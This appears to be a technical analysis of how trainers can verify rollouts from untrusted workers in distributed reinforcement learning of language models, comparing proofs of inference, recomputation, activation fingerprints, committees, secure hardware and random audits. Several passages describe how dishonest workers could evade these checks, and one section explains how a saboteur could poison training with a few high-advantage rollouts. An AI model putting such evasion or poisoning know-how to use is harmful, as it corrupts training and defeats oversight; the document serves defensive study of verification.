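A trainer that recomputes the rollouts needs one prefill over the same tokens. With 17 billion parameters in use and two operations for each, a billion tokens take

2 × 17 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations,

not counting attention scores, which add little for short sequences. An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed would finish in under 10 hours. At the speed of Anthropic's vLLM test, about 8,000 tokens per second, it would take 35 hours.

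The table compares prices at $3 an hour for an H100 and 4 cents an hour for a CPU thread.

| Task, for a billion tokens | Who does it | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making FlashProve proofs | worker | 2,500 H100-hours | $7,600 |
| Checking the proofs | trainer | 5,700 thread-hours | $230 |
| Rerunning the model at vLLM's speed | trainer | 35 H100-hours | $104 |
| Rerunning the model at half of peak speed | trainer | 10 H100-hours | $29 |

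At these prices, the trainer would pay two to eight times as much to check the proofs as to rerun the work, even if the workers made the proofs for free. If CPU threads rented for a penny an hour, checking would cost $57, which is less than the slower rerun but more than the faster one.

The proofs for a billion tokens would take up about 18 TB, over 4,000 times as much as the text, which takes up about 4 GB. A trainer with a connection of one gigabit per second would need 41 hours to receive them. Many cloud providers charge for outgoing data, and at 5 cents per gigabyte a worker would pay about $900 to upload the proofs, several times what the trainer would pay to run the model again.

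Trainers often run such a prefill anyway, as in INTELLECT-2. Yao and colleagues run the updated policy over unfinished rollouts to measure how far it has moved from the policy that began them. They call this step lightweight, although it is a full pass over the text. It assumes that the stored probabilities are genuine, so it doesn't check honesty, but it shows that it is practical for trainers to run the model again.

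The existing pass doesn't completely replace a check, because it uses the trainer's current weights, while the worker may have used a version several steps older. To reproduce the worker's own probabilities, the trainer must also run the older weights, and this second pass would cost the $29 to $104. This pass must also allow for rounding differences between machines, so it gives statistical evidence rather than a cryptographic guarantee.

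Recomputation makes the most sense when decoding is slow. Jaghouar and colleagues put recomputation at up to 100 times faster than generation, and the activation fingerprints their workers attached to help with checking slowed generation by only about 1%. If a worker could decode as fast as the trainer can prefill, the trainer would save nothing by sending out the work and checking every rollout. Proofs with FlashProve's checking times wouldn't help, because checking them would take the trainer even longer than recomputation.

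### Proofs that arrive late

More machines can raise the number of proofs per hour, but they don't shorten the time each one takes. If the run with 8.2 million tokens per step used eight GPUs, each step would last about 11 minutes, since 500 steps took 30.1 GPU-days. A prover that handled 500 tokens per second would need about 4.5 hours to prove one step's rollouts, so the project would need 25 more GPUs to keep up. Even with enough GPUs, the trainer would still have to wait for each proof to finish.

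Batching makes each FlashProve proof cheaper, but none of the 24 is ready until the whole batch finishes, after 223 seconds. *Sable* takes 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384 tokens. These delays would hardly matter in INTELLECT-2, where sending out a new policy took 14 minutes, but they would in a faster loop. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* uses a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between transfers as its reference case. If FlashProve's batch time applied there, the policy would change four times before the proofs were ready. A smaller model would be quicker to prove, but reasoning rollouts are much longer than 1,024 tokens.

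How much this delay would harm training is uncertain. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no effect on rewards from a lag of up to four steps, and the sparsity paper cites a recommendation to keep the lag within eight. Yao and colleagues found much more damage when they tested partial rollouts, where the trainer pauses the longest rollouts at the end of a step and the new policy continues them later. Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 57.3 to 45.9. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 29.4 to 19.5, and discarding every rollout more than one step old raised it only to 21.2.

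These results don't directly contradict those from INTELLECT-2, because a partial rollout contains text from several policies, whereas a finished rollout that waits for its proof comes from one. Age is also a crude measure of the problem. Yao and colleagues instead compare each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and define the shift as

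D = |p_new / p_old − 1|.

If a token's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.21, for example, D is 0.05. Discarding rollouts with an average shift above 0.005 restored the AIME score to 29.9, but the run then took 33.3 GPU-days, compared with 30.1 for ordinary training. A trainer that waited for proofs could use the same measure to decide which rollouts to keep, but it would be discarding rollouts that workers had already used a lot of compute to prove.

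Alternatively, the trainer could use rollouts immediately and check the proofs later. 孙 describes FlashProve as doing this for chat users, who receive the reply before the proof. Unlike a user who has already read a malicious reply, a trainer can undo the damage by returning to a saved checkpoint. With a 50-second step and a 223-second proof, the trainer would lose at least four or five steps of training each time a check failed. This is acceptable if cheating is rare, but in a permissionless pool an attacker could join under many names and send one false rollout from each, forcing the trainer to go back every time.

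Proving a rollout late also requires the old weights that generated it. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five checkpoints, partly to save disk space and partly because the trainer usually rejected rollouts from older ones. At one update every 50 seconds, five checkpoints would cover 250 seconds, barely longer than a FlashProve batch takes. A separate proving machine that fell behind could no longer download the weights it needed, unless the worker had kept a copy.

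### A commitment for every policy version

FlashProve's 39-minute commitment adds about 3% to the proving time if each policy version generates 8.2 million tokens. The GPU could prove about 257,000 tokens in those 39 minutes, so commitments take longer than proofs only if a version generates fewer tokens than that. The 3% figure assumes that one party makes each commitment for everyone. If 100 workers each made their own, the commitments would take three times as long as the proofs.

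The workers have little reason to each repeat this preparation. It leaves the provider with about 2.15 GB of files, according to 孙, while the weights occupy about 232 GB. The trainer could presumably prepare the files once and send them with the weights, increasing the download by less than 1%.

The delay in committing to new weights is a bigger problem than the compute, at least for the largest models. With an update every 14 minutes, the trainer would publish two or three new versions of a 400-billion-parameter policy before it finished committing to the first. It could commit to several versions at once on different GPUs, but each commitment would still arrive 39 minutes late. If the time is proportional to the number of weights, FlashProve would need about three minutes for a 32-billion-parameter policy and 41 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter one. Three minutes is short compared with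 INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer, and 41 seconds just fits into a 50-second step.

Workers can generate text while the trainer is still making the weight commitment, as long as the generation doesn't depend on it. In *Sable*, workers must wait because the random seed depends partly on a hash of the commitment. A trainer could avoid this wait by using an ordinary hash of the checkpoint in the seed instead.

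### Could sparse updates make commitments cheaper?

Most of a policy's weights don't change from one training step to the next, at least in the 16-bit form that workers use. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* measured this in five models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each trained for 400 steps. On average, a step left about 99% of the BF16 weights unchanged, and more than 98% stayed the same over eight steps.

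This happens because the trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight and rounds it to BF16 before running the model. A weight has to change by about 1/256 of its size before the rounded value changes. At a typical learning rate, one step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight of 0.01, which needs a change of about 0.00004, usually rounds to the same value. The small changes add up in the precise copy and eventually change the rounded value. Learning rates high enough to change many more weights at once made training unstable in the same experiments.

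The paper uses this to send each worker a 140 MB list of changed values instead of all 14 GB of weights for a 7-billion-parameter model. The worker then rebuilds exactly the same weights. If the same ratio held for INTELLECT-2, the 62 GB transfer would be about 620 MB and take 8 seconds instead of 14 minutes. Proofs and commitments would then be the longest delays in the loop.

Some kinds of commitment can benefit in the same way. An elliptic-curve commitment is a sum such as 3G₁ + 5G₂ + 2G₃ + 7G₄, with one term for each weight. If the third weight changes from 2 to 4, the trainer only has to add 2G₃ to the old commitment. If 1% of the weights change, updating the commitment takes about 1% of the work of recomputing it, so zkLLM's 986-second commitment to a 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly 10 seconds to update. The saving requires a fixed scale for converting weights to integers.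 If the scale depends on the largest weight in a matrix, a change to that weight can alter every integer in the matrix.

Commitments built on hash functions, such as those of FlashProve and *Sable*, don't allow this shortcut, because they spread each weight over many positions before hashing. For example, a simple code might turn the weights 3 and 5 into the values of 3 + 5x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23. If the second weight becomes 6, all four values change, to 9, 15, 21 and 27, so the trainer has to hash everything again.

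A trainer could still avoid most of the new commitments by keeping an old one and accounting for the changes itself. Multilinear extensions add up in the same way as the matrices they represent, so if Δ is the matrix of changes,

W̃_new(r) = W̃_old(r) + Δ̃(r)

at any point r. The worker would prove the value of W̃_old(r) with the old commitment, and the trainer would add Δ̃(r), which it can calculate because it knows every change. Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose extension is 1 + 2x + y. Its value at (3, 10) is 17. If the last entry changes from 4 to 5, then Δ̃ is xy, which is 30 at that point. The sum is 47, the value of the new matrix's extension.

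This method works with either kind of commitment, but it would require changes to the proof protocol and the verifier. The list of changed weights grows as training moves further from the committed version. The sparsity paper cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of the parameters between widely separated checkpoints, so the trainer might need a new commitment only occasionally. The trainer could instead evaluate W̃_new(r) directly. For Maverick, this takes a pass over 400 billion weights for each set of random points, about as many multiplications as running the model on 24 tokens. If 1% of the weights have changed, the sparse method cuts this pass to about 4 billion.

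Sparse updates don't reduce the main term in the cost formula. A changed weight can alter the intermediate values of every token it is used to process, and each rollout has new tokens anyway. FlashProve would still need about 2,500 H100-hours to prove the billion tokens, even if the commitments required no compute.

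## What cheaper checks exist, and would proving a random sample be enough?

INTELLECT-2 and grail accept rollouts from strangers without requiring a proof of inference. Workers send a fingerprint of the computation, a few bytes per token, and a validator that has the weights reruns the model to check whether it gets nearly the same fingerprint.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

INTELLECT-2 uses TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which fingerprints the last hidden state, the row of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token. An ordinary hash of this row wouldn't work, because machines round differently and the smallest difference changes the whole hash. TOPLOC instead uses only the 128 largest entries, which rounding affects least, and records them once every 32 tokens.

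Storing the position and value of an entry would take 6 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using 2 bytes per coefficient. If there were only two large entries, a 7 at position 3 and a 5 at position 6, the line 3x + 9 would pass through both modulo 11, because 18 leaves a remainder of 7 and 27 leaves a remainder of 5. The worker would send the coefficients 3 and 9. The validator would find the largest entries in its own run, evaluate the line at their positions and compare the results with its own values. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, so the fingerprints for a billion tokens would take up about 8 GB, compared with 18 TB for FlashProve proofs.

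The validator rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent (roughly, the wrong power of two), or if the remaining digits differ too much. The table shows the most extreme results from the experiments.

| What differed between worker and validator | Values with the wrong exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Attention software | at most 28 |
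| Extra instructions hidden in the prompt | at least 67 |
| Model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues list harder cases. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference is small, so the check may be reliable only when both sides use the same hardware and attention software. Slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. Successive policies in reinforcement learning differ only slightly, so a worker that kept the previous step's weights instead of downloading the new ones might pass the check.

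The grail platform fingerprints every token. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that grail's workers take the 32 largest hidden-state dimensions, round them on a logarithmic scale and compress them into a 4-byte sketch. Validators adjust their tolerance for differences between machines. The paper gives the security as about 148 bits. That figure must combine several tokens, because one sketch has only 32 bits.

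Random projections can make fingerprints even smaller. In *DiFR*, the worker and validator use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of activations to between 2 and 32 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation. To detect the subtler change of storing attention values in 8 bits, the method needed about 0.3 bytes per token on Llama 3.1 8B, half as much as TOPLOC. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on two different kinds of GPU, it needed 7 bytes, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

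### Text that the policy did not write

A fingerprint shows that the worker ran the policy over a text, but not that the policy generated it. A worker could copy a solution from a dataset, run one prefill over it and send correct fingerprints. It could also decode with a small model and then prefill with the policy. Because prefill is much faster than decoding, this could still save most of the work, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect it. *DiFR* argues that cheating with a model that needs less compute saves nothing, because the worker must still run the right model to make the fingerprints, but that run can be a prefill.

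Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also examined the probability that the policy gives to each token. In honest rollouts, most of these probabilities are close to 1. When a smaller model writes the text, a second cluster appears near 0. To stop workers from ending rollouts early, the validators required the end marker to have a probability above 0.1, unless the rollout had reached its maximum length. This rule must reject some honest work, because a worker that samples correctly will sometimes draw an end marker whose probability is below 0.1.

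A shared random seed gives a stricter test. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, and the seed produces noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.3, so the program chooses the second token. A validator with the same seed adds the same noise to its own scores. If the worker reports the first token, its total is 0.3 below the highest, which might be an unusually large rounding difference. If the worker reports the third, the gap is 2.1, which rounding can't plausibly explain.

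Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens, after capping the largest ones. The worker sends only the text and does no extra work. An honest worker and the validator agree on more than 98% of tokens. In the experiments, the test almost perfectly separated 4-bit quantisation from honest inference within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to do the same for 8-bit attention storage. It detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, and a copied solution should be at least as easy to detect.

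To detect subtle changes, the trainer therefore tests a batch of rollouts as a whole. The result also depends on which machines the trainer accepts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching between two common serving programs changed the results about as much as storing attention data in 8 bits did, so a trainer that allows both programs may miss the quantisation. A worker can also choose between tokens that are nearly tied. If 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token rollout are near-ties, the worker can try either token at about 20 places and keep the version it prefers.

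### Having other workers check

Fingerprints and shared seeds both require a validator that the trainer and the workers trust. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead spreads the checking across the network. A public random function picks one machine to generate a text and several others to verify it with a prefill. The machines receive both kinds of job in the same format, so they can't easily work honestly only on the jobs that others will check.

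Verifiers also have a reason to cheat, since most results are correct and a verifier could approve everything without running the model. To prevent this, each verifier first commits to its hidden states. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, then picks random positions where the verifier must reveal its values. The verifier loses a deposit if those values differ from the worker's by more than rounding allows.

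Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the work of inference. Their formula divides the prompt's length by that of the whole sequence, which can't be right in general because the prefill must also cover the answer. The ratio depends on how efficiently the worker decodes. Jaghouar and colleagues report checks up to 100 times faster than generation, while *DiFR* cites prefill speeds only three to five times those of decoding. Each additional verifier adds to the work by repeating the prefill.

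A small committee can have a dishonest majority even when most of the network is honest. If 30 of 100 verifiers are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 16% of the time. VeriLLM lets a worker appeal once to a new committee, and its security analysis assumes an honest majority in the whole network. Deposits make it expensive for one attacker to register enough machines to break that assumption.

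Verde, a protocol from the company Gensyn, needs only one honest worker. At least two workers run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee reruns only the first operation on which they disagree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a similar protocol that finds this operation by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. In a computation with a million steps, the referee first asks for both workers' results at step 500,000. If those results match, the first disagreement is in the second half. After about 20 questions, only one step remains.

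Honest workers must get identical bits for this to work, so Verde uses operations that fix the order of additions. At least two workers must also do every job, which doubles the compute. That adds far less compute than a proof, but more than a trainer needs for its own prefill. If the same attacker controls both workers, they can agree on a false result and no dispute arises.

### Secure hardware

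A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying the program. The trainer only has to check the signature, with no proof or second run of the model. The same statement could cover sampling, tool calls and rewards, which a proof of the forward pass leaves out.

The slowdown is small on suitable hardware. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 20% for Nvidia's H100. But only certain Nvidia GPUs offer this protection, so requiring it would exclude most of the consumer machines that INTELLECT-2 was meant to attract. Protected CPUs are more widely available but much slower. In the paper's own tests, running a full-precision model inside one took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary GPU inference.

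The trainer also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Wang and colleagues point to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect evidence such as the timing of memory access. These attacks are a greater concern when a stranger owns the machine and can tamper with it undisturbed. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could produce valid signatures for rollouts the chip never generated, so a trainer that relied on secure hardware would still have reason to rerun a few rollouts.

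### Hiding test tokens in a private prompt

Some users encrypt their prompts so that the provider can run the model without reading them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use this secrecy to test the provider. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the attention mask so that they and the real prompt don't affect each other. The user then compares the scores returned for these tokens with a public table of the scores the right model gives. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it has to treat every token as one.

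Honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9, measured as the sum of absolute differences between scores. The smallest difference for an altered model was 471, after a single step of fine-tuning. A threshold between 15 and 20 therefore separated honest runs from altered models.

However, a provider can leave out some tokens. If a 100-token prompt has three test tokens added and the provider omits one of the 103 at random, it has a 97% chance of omitting a real token and passing. The check also doesn't cover random sampling, and a trusted party has to build the table. In reinforcement learning, that party would have to rebuild it for every new policy.

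One of Pal and colleagues' protocols was about 15 times faster than zkLLM for a single forward pass of LLaMA-2-7B. That would be 26 to 41 seconds if zkLLM takes 388 to 620 seconds, and generating text requires one pass for every new token. Provers from 2026 are much faster. A trainer also doesn't need to hide its prompts from the workers.

### The arithmetic of a random sample

Proofs might be affordable if workers had to provide them for only some rollouts. Suppose the trainer audits each rollout with probability p, independently of the others. One false rollout escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false rollouts all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

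1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table assumes that an audit always detects a false rollout and that proving takes 70 times as long as the baseline in Anthropic's FlashProve test.

| Audit rate | Average proving overhead | 1 false rollout | 10 false rollouts | 100 false rollouts | 300 false rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
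| 5% | 3.5 | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 7 | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Proving a random 1% of rollouts reduces the overhead from a factor of 70 to 0.7. For a billion tokens, FlashProve would need about 25 H100-hours instead of 2,500. A trainer could rerun the model on all billion tokens in 10 to 35 H100-hours, so proving 1% of rollouts takes about as much compute as recomputing all of them. Recomputing only a random 1% would take less than half an hour of GPU time.

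Even an average overhead of 0.7 is a best case, because it assumes full batches. If a worker has to prove a single short rollout, FlashProve runs at 17 tokens per second instead of 111, and the average overhead at a 1% audit rate rises to about 4.6. To avoid this, several audited rollouts from the same policy version would have to share a prover.

Sampling rollouts doesn't shorten the commitment to the weights either. If a policy version generates 8.2 million tokens, proving 1% of them takes about 12 minutes, but FlashProve needs 39 minutes to commit to a 400-billion-parameter model. Including the commitment raises the overhead from 0.7 to about 3. The trainer could instead pick 1% of the training steps and audit every rollout from those steps, which would also cut the number of commitments by 99%. But a worker that cheated in only one step would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, however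 many false rollouts it sent.

### How large must a deposit be?

At an audit rate of 1%, a worker can expect to get 99 false rollouts accepted before the trainer catches one. A deposit can make this unprofitable. If a false rollout saves the worker g, and being caught costs it a deposit D, its expected gain from one more false rollout is

(1 − p)g − pD.

This is negative when D is greater than g(1 − p)/p. At p = 1%, the deposit must be more than 99 times the saving. If cheating saves one cent per rollout, a deposit of $1 is just enough.

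This assumes that the trainer learns the result of each audit before accepting the next rollout. But proofs take minutes, so a worker could send 1,000 false rollouts before the first result arrives. It would gain about 990g and almost certainly lose the deposit, but only once. To deter this, the deposit would have to exceed 990g, or the trainer would have to withhold payment until the audits were finished.

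Jaghouar and colleagues describe the same incentive for TOPLOC. A validator can check randomly chosen batches and penalise failures, and workers don't know which batches it will choose.

### Committing before the draw

Random audits deter cheating only if workers commit to their rollouts before anyone draws the sample. A worker that knew the sample in advance could run the policy for the audited rollouts and a model that needs less compute for the rest. A worker that could replace rollouts after the draw could cheat the same way, by waiting to see which ones it had to prove.

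Uploading the text is enough for a complete proof, because only one text is valid once the weights, prompt and random seed are fixed. Checks that cover only part of the computation, such as NanoZK's checks of randomly chosen layers, also need a commitment to the computation's intermediate values.

The draw has to be unpredictable, so INTELLECT-2's formula for assigning tasks would be unsuitable because workers could calculate the result in advance. The trainer must also treat a missing proof as a failed audit, or a dishonest worker would go offline whenever the draw picked one of its false rollouts.

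### Sampled audits with weaker tests

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for companies that serve models over the internet. While the company generates text normally, it records the model's scores for the most likely tokens, about 1 KB per token, and sends the customer a commitment to those scores. An auditor poses as a customer and demands evidence for a few responses. For each one, the company must run a full-precision version of the model over the same tokens and prove how far the recorded scores were from the full-precision scores.

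The auditor counts the tokens at which the two probability distributions differ by more than 0.1. For LLaMA3-70B, these made up 0.017% of tokens with honest 16-bit inference, 1.7% with 8-bit inference and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced it. Recording the scores reduced throughput by 1% or less.

Guo and colleagues set the thresholds so that fewer than one honest response in 100,000 would fail. At that setting, an audit detected a substituted model in 42% to 99% of responses, but 8-bit inference in only 1.3% to 10.3%. If an audit detects a false response with probability q, the formula becomes

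1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ.

If an auditor checks 1% of responses and each check of a false response has a 1.3% chance of detecting it (q = 1.3%), a cheat could send about 23,000 false responses before the auditor had a 95% chance of catching it. If every check of a false response detected it, that number would fall to 299.

Auditing a random sample is enough to catch a company that cheats often to save money. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests. If each audit has a 1% chance of detecting a false response, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the company, however many requests it serves. Their prototype uses a protected CPU instead of a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor has to trust the CPU's manufacturer. The audits would also miss a worker that sent only a few false rollouts to sabotage training.

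*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that samples values within a single run of the model. The prover commits to all intermediate values with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a random value in the output layer, and the prover reveals it along with the weights and earlier values that produced it. The verifier checks the calculation, picks one of those earlier values at random, and repeats the process back to the input.

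For a 64-token input to LLaMA-2-7B, the prover took 5.8 milliseconds to commit, and the verifier took 12 milliseconds to check a proof of about 3.4 MB. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with the same model on the same machine. These times overstate the sampling protocol's advantage because the two systems offer very different guarantees. The sampling protocol assumes that a dishonest prover runs another model, which changes values throughout the computation. In tests with the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2-7B, the differences were small in the early layers and grew towards the output. Three kinds of forged computation also failed the check. In one, an optimiser adjusted the values to imitate the real model, and none of the 3.5 million random paths tested through them passed.

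A prover that runs the right model and changes one value is much harder to catch. In a layer of 4,096 values, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the changed one. A 50% chance of reaching it would take about 2,800 paths, or nearly 10 GB of proofs if each path needs its own. Freivalds' check would catch a wrong entry anywhere in a matrix product, but the prover would have to send the whole matrix. The paper leaves security against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. The protocol is therefore better at catching provers who save compute by substituting another model than at catching saboteurs who want to change one important token.

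### When a few bad rollouts still do harm

Random sampling works well against workers that cheat to save money, because a few false rollouts save them almost nothing. But a saboteur may need only a few false rollouts in the training data, and might be willing to lose a deposit to get them there.

GRPO gives the most weight to rare results. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts for a task fail and a saboteur supplies the only success. Its solution reaches the right answer but contains behaviour the trainer doesn't want. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so this rollout has an advantage of 3.87. If half the group had succeeded, its advantage would have been 1. A saboteur would therefore have the most influence by targeting tasks that the policy rarely solves.

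At a 1% audit rate, ten false rollouts would all go undetected 90% of the time. The trainer would have to audit 26% of all rollouts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten, for an average overhead of about 18. Catching a single false rollout with the same probability would require auditing 95%, which is almost as much work as proving everything.

If the trainer can audit only a limited number of rollouts, it could choose them better by using their advantages. It might check every rollout with an advantage above 3 or below −3, along with a random 1% of the others. Rollouts this unusual within their groups are a small share of the total, but they can have a large effect on training. The trainer would have to finish these checks before updating the policy, so a prefill would work much better than a proof that takes minutes.

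### Who would still want a proof?

Customers of a closed model can't recompute its outputs because they don't have the weights. Recomputation is also impractical for customers of an open model who don't have a suitable GPU. Both groups need evidence they can check on an ordinary computer. For open models, *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a customer use Llama 2-70B with 179 MB of local storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model locally.

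A public ledger that pays workers automatically also can't rerun the model, because storing 62 GB of weights on a blockchain and running a prefill there would be far too expensive. VeriLLM relies on committees for this reason, and Wang and colleagues consider it uneconomic even to check large machine-learning proofs on a blockchain. FlashProve's 18.78 MB proofs would probably have to be made much smaller before a blockchain could check them, for example through a second proof that the first one is valid. Workers would then no longer depend on a validator's honesty. INTELLECT-2's workers had to trust the project's own validators to judge their files fairly, but a worker with a valid proof could show anyone that a rejection was wrong.

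An outside auditor might want to check a company's model without receiving its weights. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* suggests that a regulator could ask for a commitment to a certified model, send queries and verify the responses. But if the company could recognise those queries, it could use the certified model only for them. An auditor could avoid this problem by drawing past responses at random from a log the company had already committed to, and asking for proofs of those. The same method would work for logged rollouts, though it would show only that a particular version of the policy had generated them, not that the company had trained on them.

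## How far could the overhead fall?

A prover runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, carries out the sum-checks, proves the lookups, hashes data, and moves data between memory and processors. Some of this work grows with the number of multiplications in the model, and some only with the number of values the model produces. The difference matters because a large model does far more multiplications per value than a small one.

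### Where the time goes

zkGPT's timings give a rough breakdown for a language model. Of the 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, lookups took 12.1 and the layer-by-layer sum-checks took 5.7, which leaves about 4 seconds for everything else.

Provers built on hash functions spend their time differently. *GPU-Accelerated WHIR Proving on Apple Silicon* describes a prover for WHIR, a recent hash-based commitment scheme. The prover's main tasks are expanding the data with an error-correcting code, building Merkle trees, and grinding. Grinding means searching for a number whose hash meets a target, such as 20 leading zero bits, which takes about a million tries. A cheating prover would have to repeat the search each time it wanted a new challenge, so the verifier can make fewer spot checks. All three tasks suit a GPU. The sum-checks between them ran on the CPU, because each round has to wait for the one before.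 FlashProve runs about 2,000 sum-checks per inference, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

Moving the weights probably takes up little of FlashProve's time. Over a 50 GB/s link, one pass over Maverick's 232 GB of weights would take about 5 of the 221 seconds that a batch needs. About 52 of the 221 seconds don't depend on batch size, so even an unlimited batch would raise the speed only from 111 to about 145 tokens per second.

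The table shows how the work grows when m tokens pass through a d × d weight matrix.

| Part of the work | Grows with | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | multiplications | md² |
| Sum-check for the product | activations and weights | md + d² |
| Tying the weights to their commitment | weights | d² |
| Lookups and commitments to intermediate values | activations | md |
| Moving data | activations and weights | md + d² |

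Hashing grows with the amount of data that the prover commits to or opens.

### Why wider models have lower overhead

A typical transformer layer of width d does about 12d² multiplications per token and produces roughly 20d intermediate values, or about 0.6d multiplications per value. This ratio is about 2,500 at a width of 4,096 and 9,800 at a width of 16,384. If the prover does the same work for each value, making the model four times as wide cuts the proving work per multiplication to a quarter, provided enough tokens share the work on the weights.

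Measurements of *zkLLMPoT* fit this pattern. With 512-token sequences, the operations it covers took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the others, but its proof took only two or three times as long.

Attention scores don't benefit in the same way. In a head of width 128, each score accounts for about 256 multiplications, and designers usually widen a model by adding heads rather than widening each one. The overhead will therefore fall more slowly on long rollouts, where attention takes up much of the proving time.

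### What the trend shows

The research group behind ZKML and ZKTorch reports that its proving time for GPT-2 fell from about 3,600 seconds per token to 1.5 seconds in three years, a gain of 2,400-fold, or about 13-fold a year. But 3,600 seconds is the time for a whole proof. Starting from ZKTorch's figure of 159 seconds per token, the gain is about 106-fold. By August 2025, zkGPT had already averaged 0.68 seconds.

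FlashProve and VerInf are easier to compare because both proved inference of Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve's batched speed is about 5,700 times VerInf's, and 杨 gives figures of 5,000 and 5,500. Batching accounts for a factor of more than six, so FlashProve is only about 900 times as fast on a single request. VerInf also ran on a DGX Spark, and an H100 has about 12 times the memory bandwidth. If speed depends mainly on bandwidth, better cryptography and software account for the remaining factor of about 75.

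Neither trend is a reliable guide to future overhead. At 13-fold a year, FlashProve's overhead of 72 would fall to about 5 by November 2027 and 0.4 by November 2028. At 0.4, proving a text would take less GPU time than running the model over it, even though the prover normally has to run the model first. Provers can also benefit only once from adopting batching and switching from CPUs to GPUs.

Older overhead figures are also a poor starting point for a trend. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) puts the overhead at 1,000, but its own timings give about 75. The paper tests six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with activation functions. These networks have no attention or softmax, so we can't infer much about language models from either figure, and the closeness of 75 to FlashProve's 72 is a coincidence.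 Researchers were still quoting an overhead of more than 1,000 in May 2026.

### Where further gains could come from

A rough calculation shows how little time a prover with low overhead would have. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 does about 500 trillion multiplications per second in its tensor units, the circuits built for matrix products. Its ordinary integer units can do perhaps 3 trillion multiplications per second in a 31-bit field. At a width of 4,096, the model does 2,500 of the 8-bit multiplications per intermediate value. In the time those take, the integer units could do only about 15 field multiplications, while the improved form of logUp needs about 43 for each value it looks up. If every value needed one lookup, the overhead from lookups alone, before any commitments, would be about 3 at this width and less than 1 at a width of 16,384.

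On an H100, sum-check runs about 14 times as fast in a 31-bit field as in the 254-bit field of a common elliptic curve. Provers that use elliptic curves could become much faster by switching to smaller fields, but many hash-based provers already use them.

**Tensor units.** A prover can split a 31-bit number into four 8-bit pieces, so one field multiplication becomes 16 small ones. At peak speed, an H100's tensor units could then do about 60 trillion field multiplications per second, 20 times as many as its integer units. Only work that the prover can arrange as matrix products would benefit, which includes some kinds of encoding but not hashing. If the work that takes up half of the prover's time ran 20 times as fast, the whole proof would be only 1.9 times as fast. If that work took up 90% of the time, the proof would be about 7 times as fast.

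**Faster sum-checks.** Dao, DeStefano and colleagues call the prover's work in sum-check a concrete bottleneck in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (2026). One of their three techniques reduces the number of field multiplications when a sum contains products of many polynomials. The sum-check for a matrix product multiplies only two polynomials, so this technique may help more with other parts of a proof.

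Better codes and hash functions would speed up commitments in every hash-based prover. Giving up secrecy, which a trainer doesn't need, would help much less. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to a hash-based proof system for about 3% more prover time, so a trainer that dropped zero knowledge from such a system would save about 3%.

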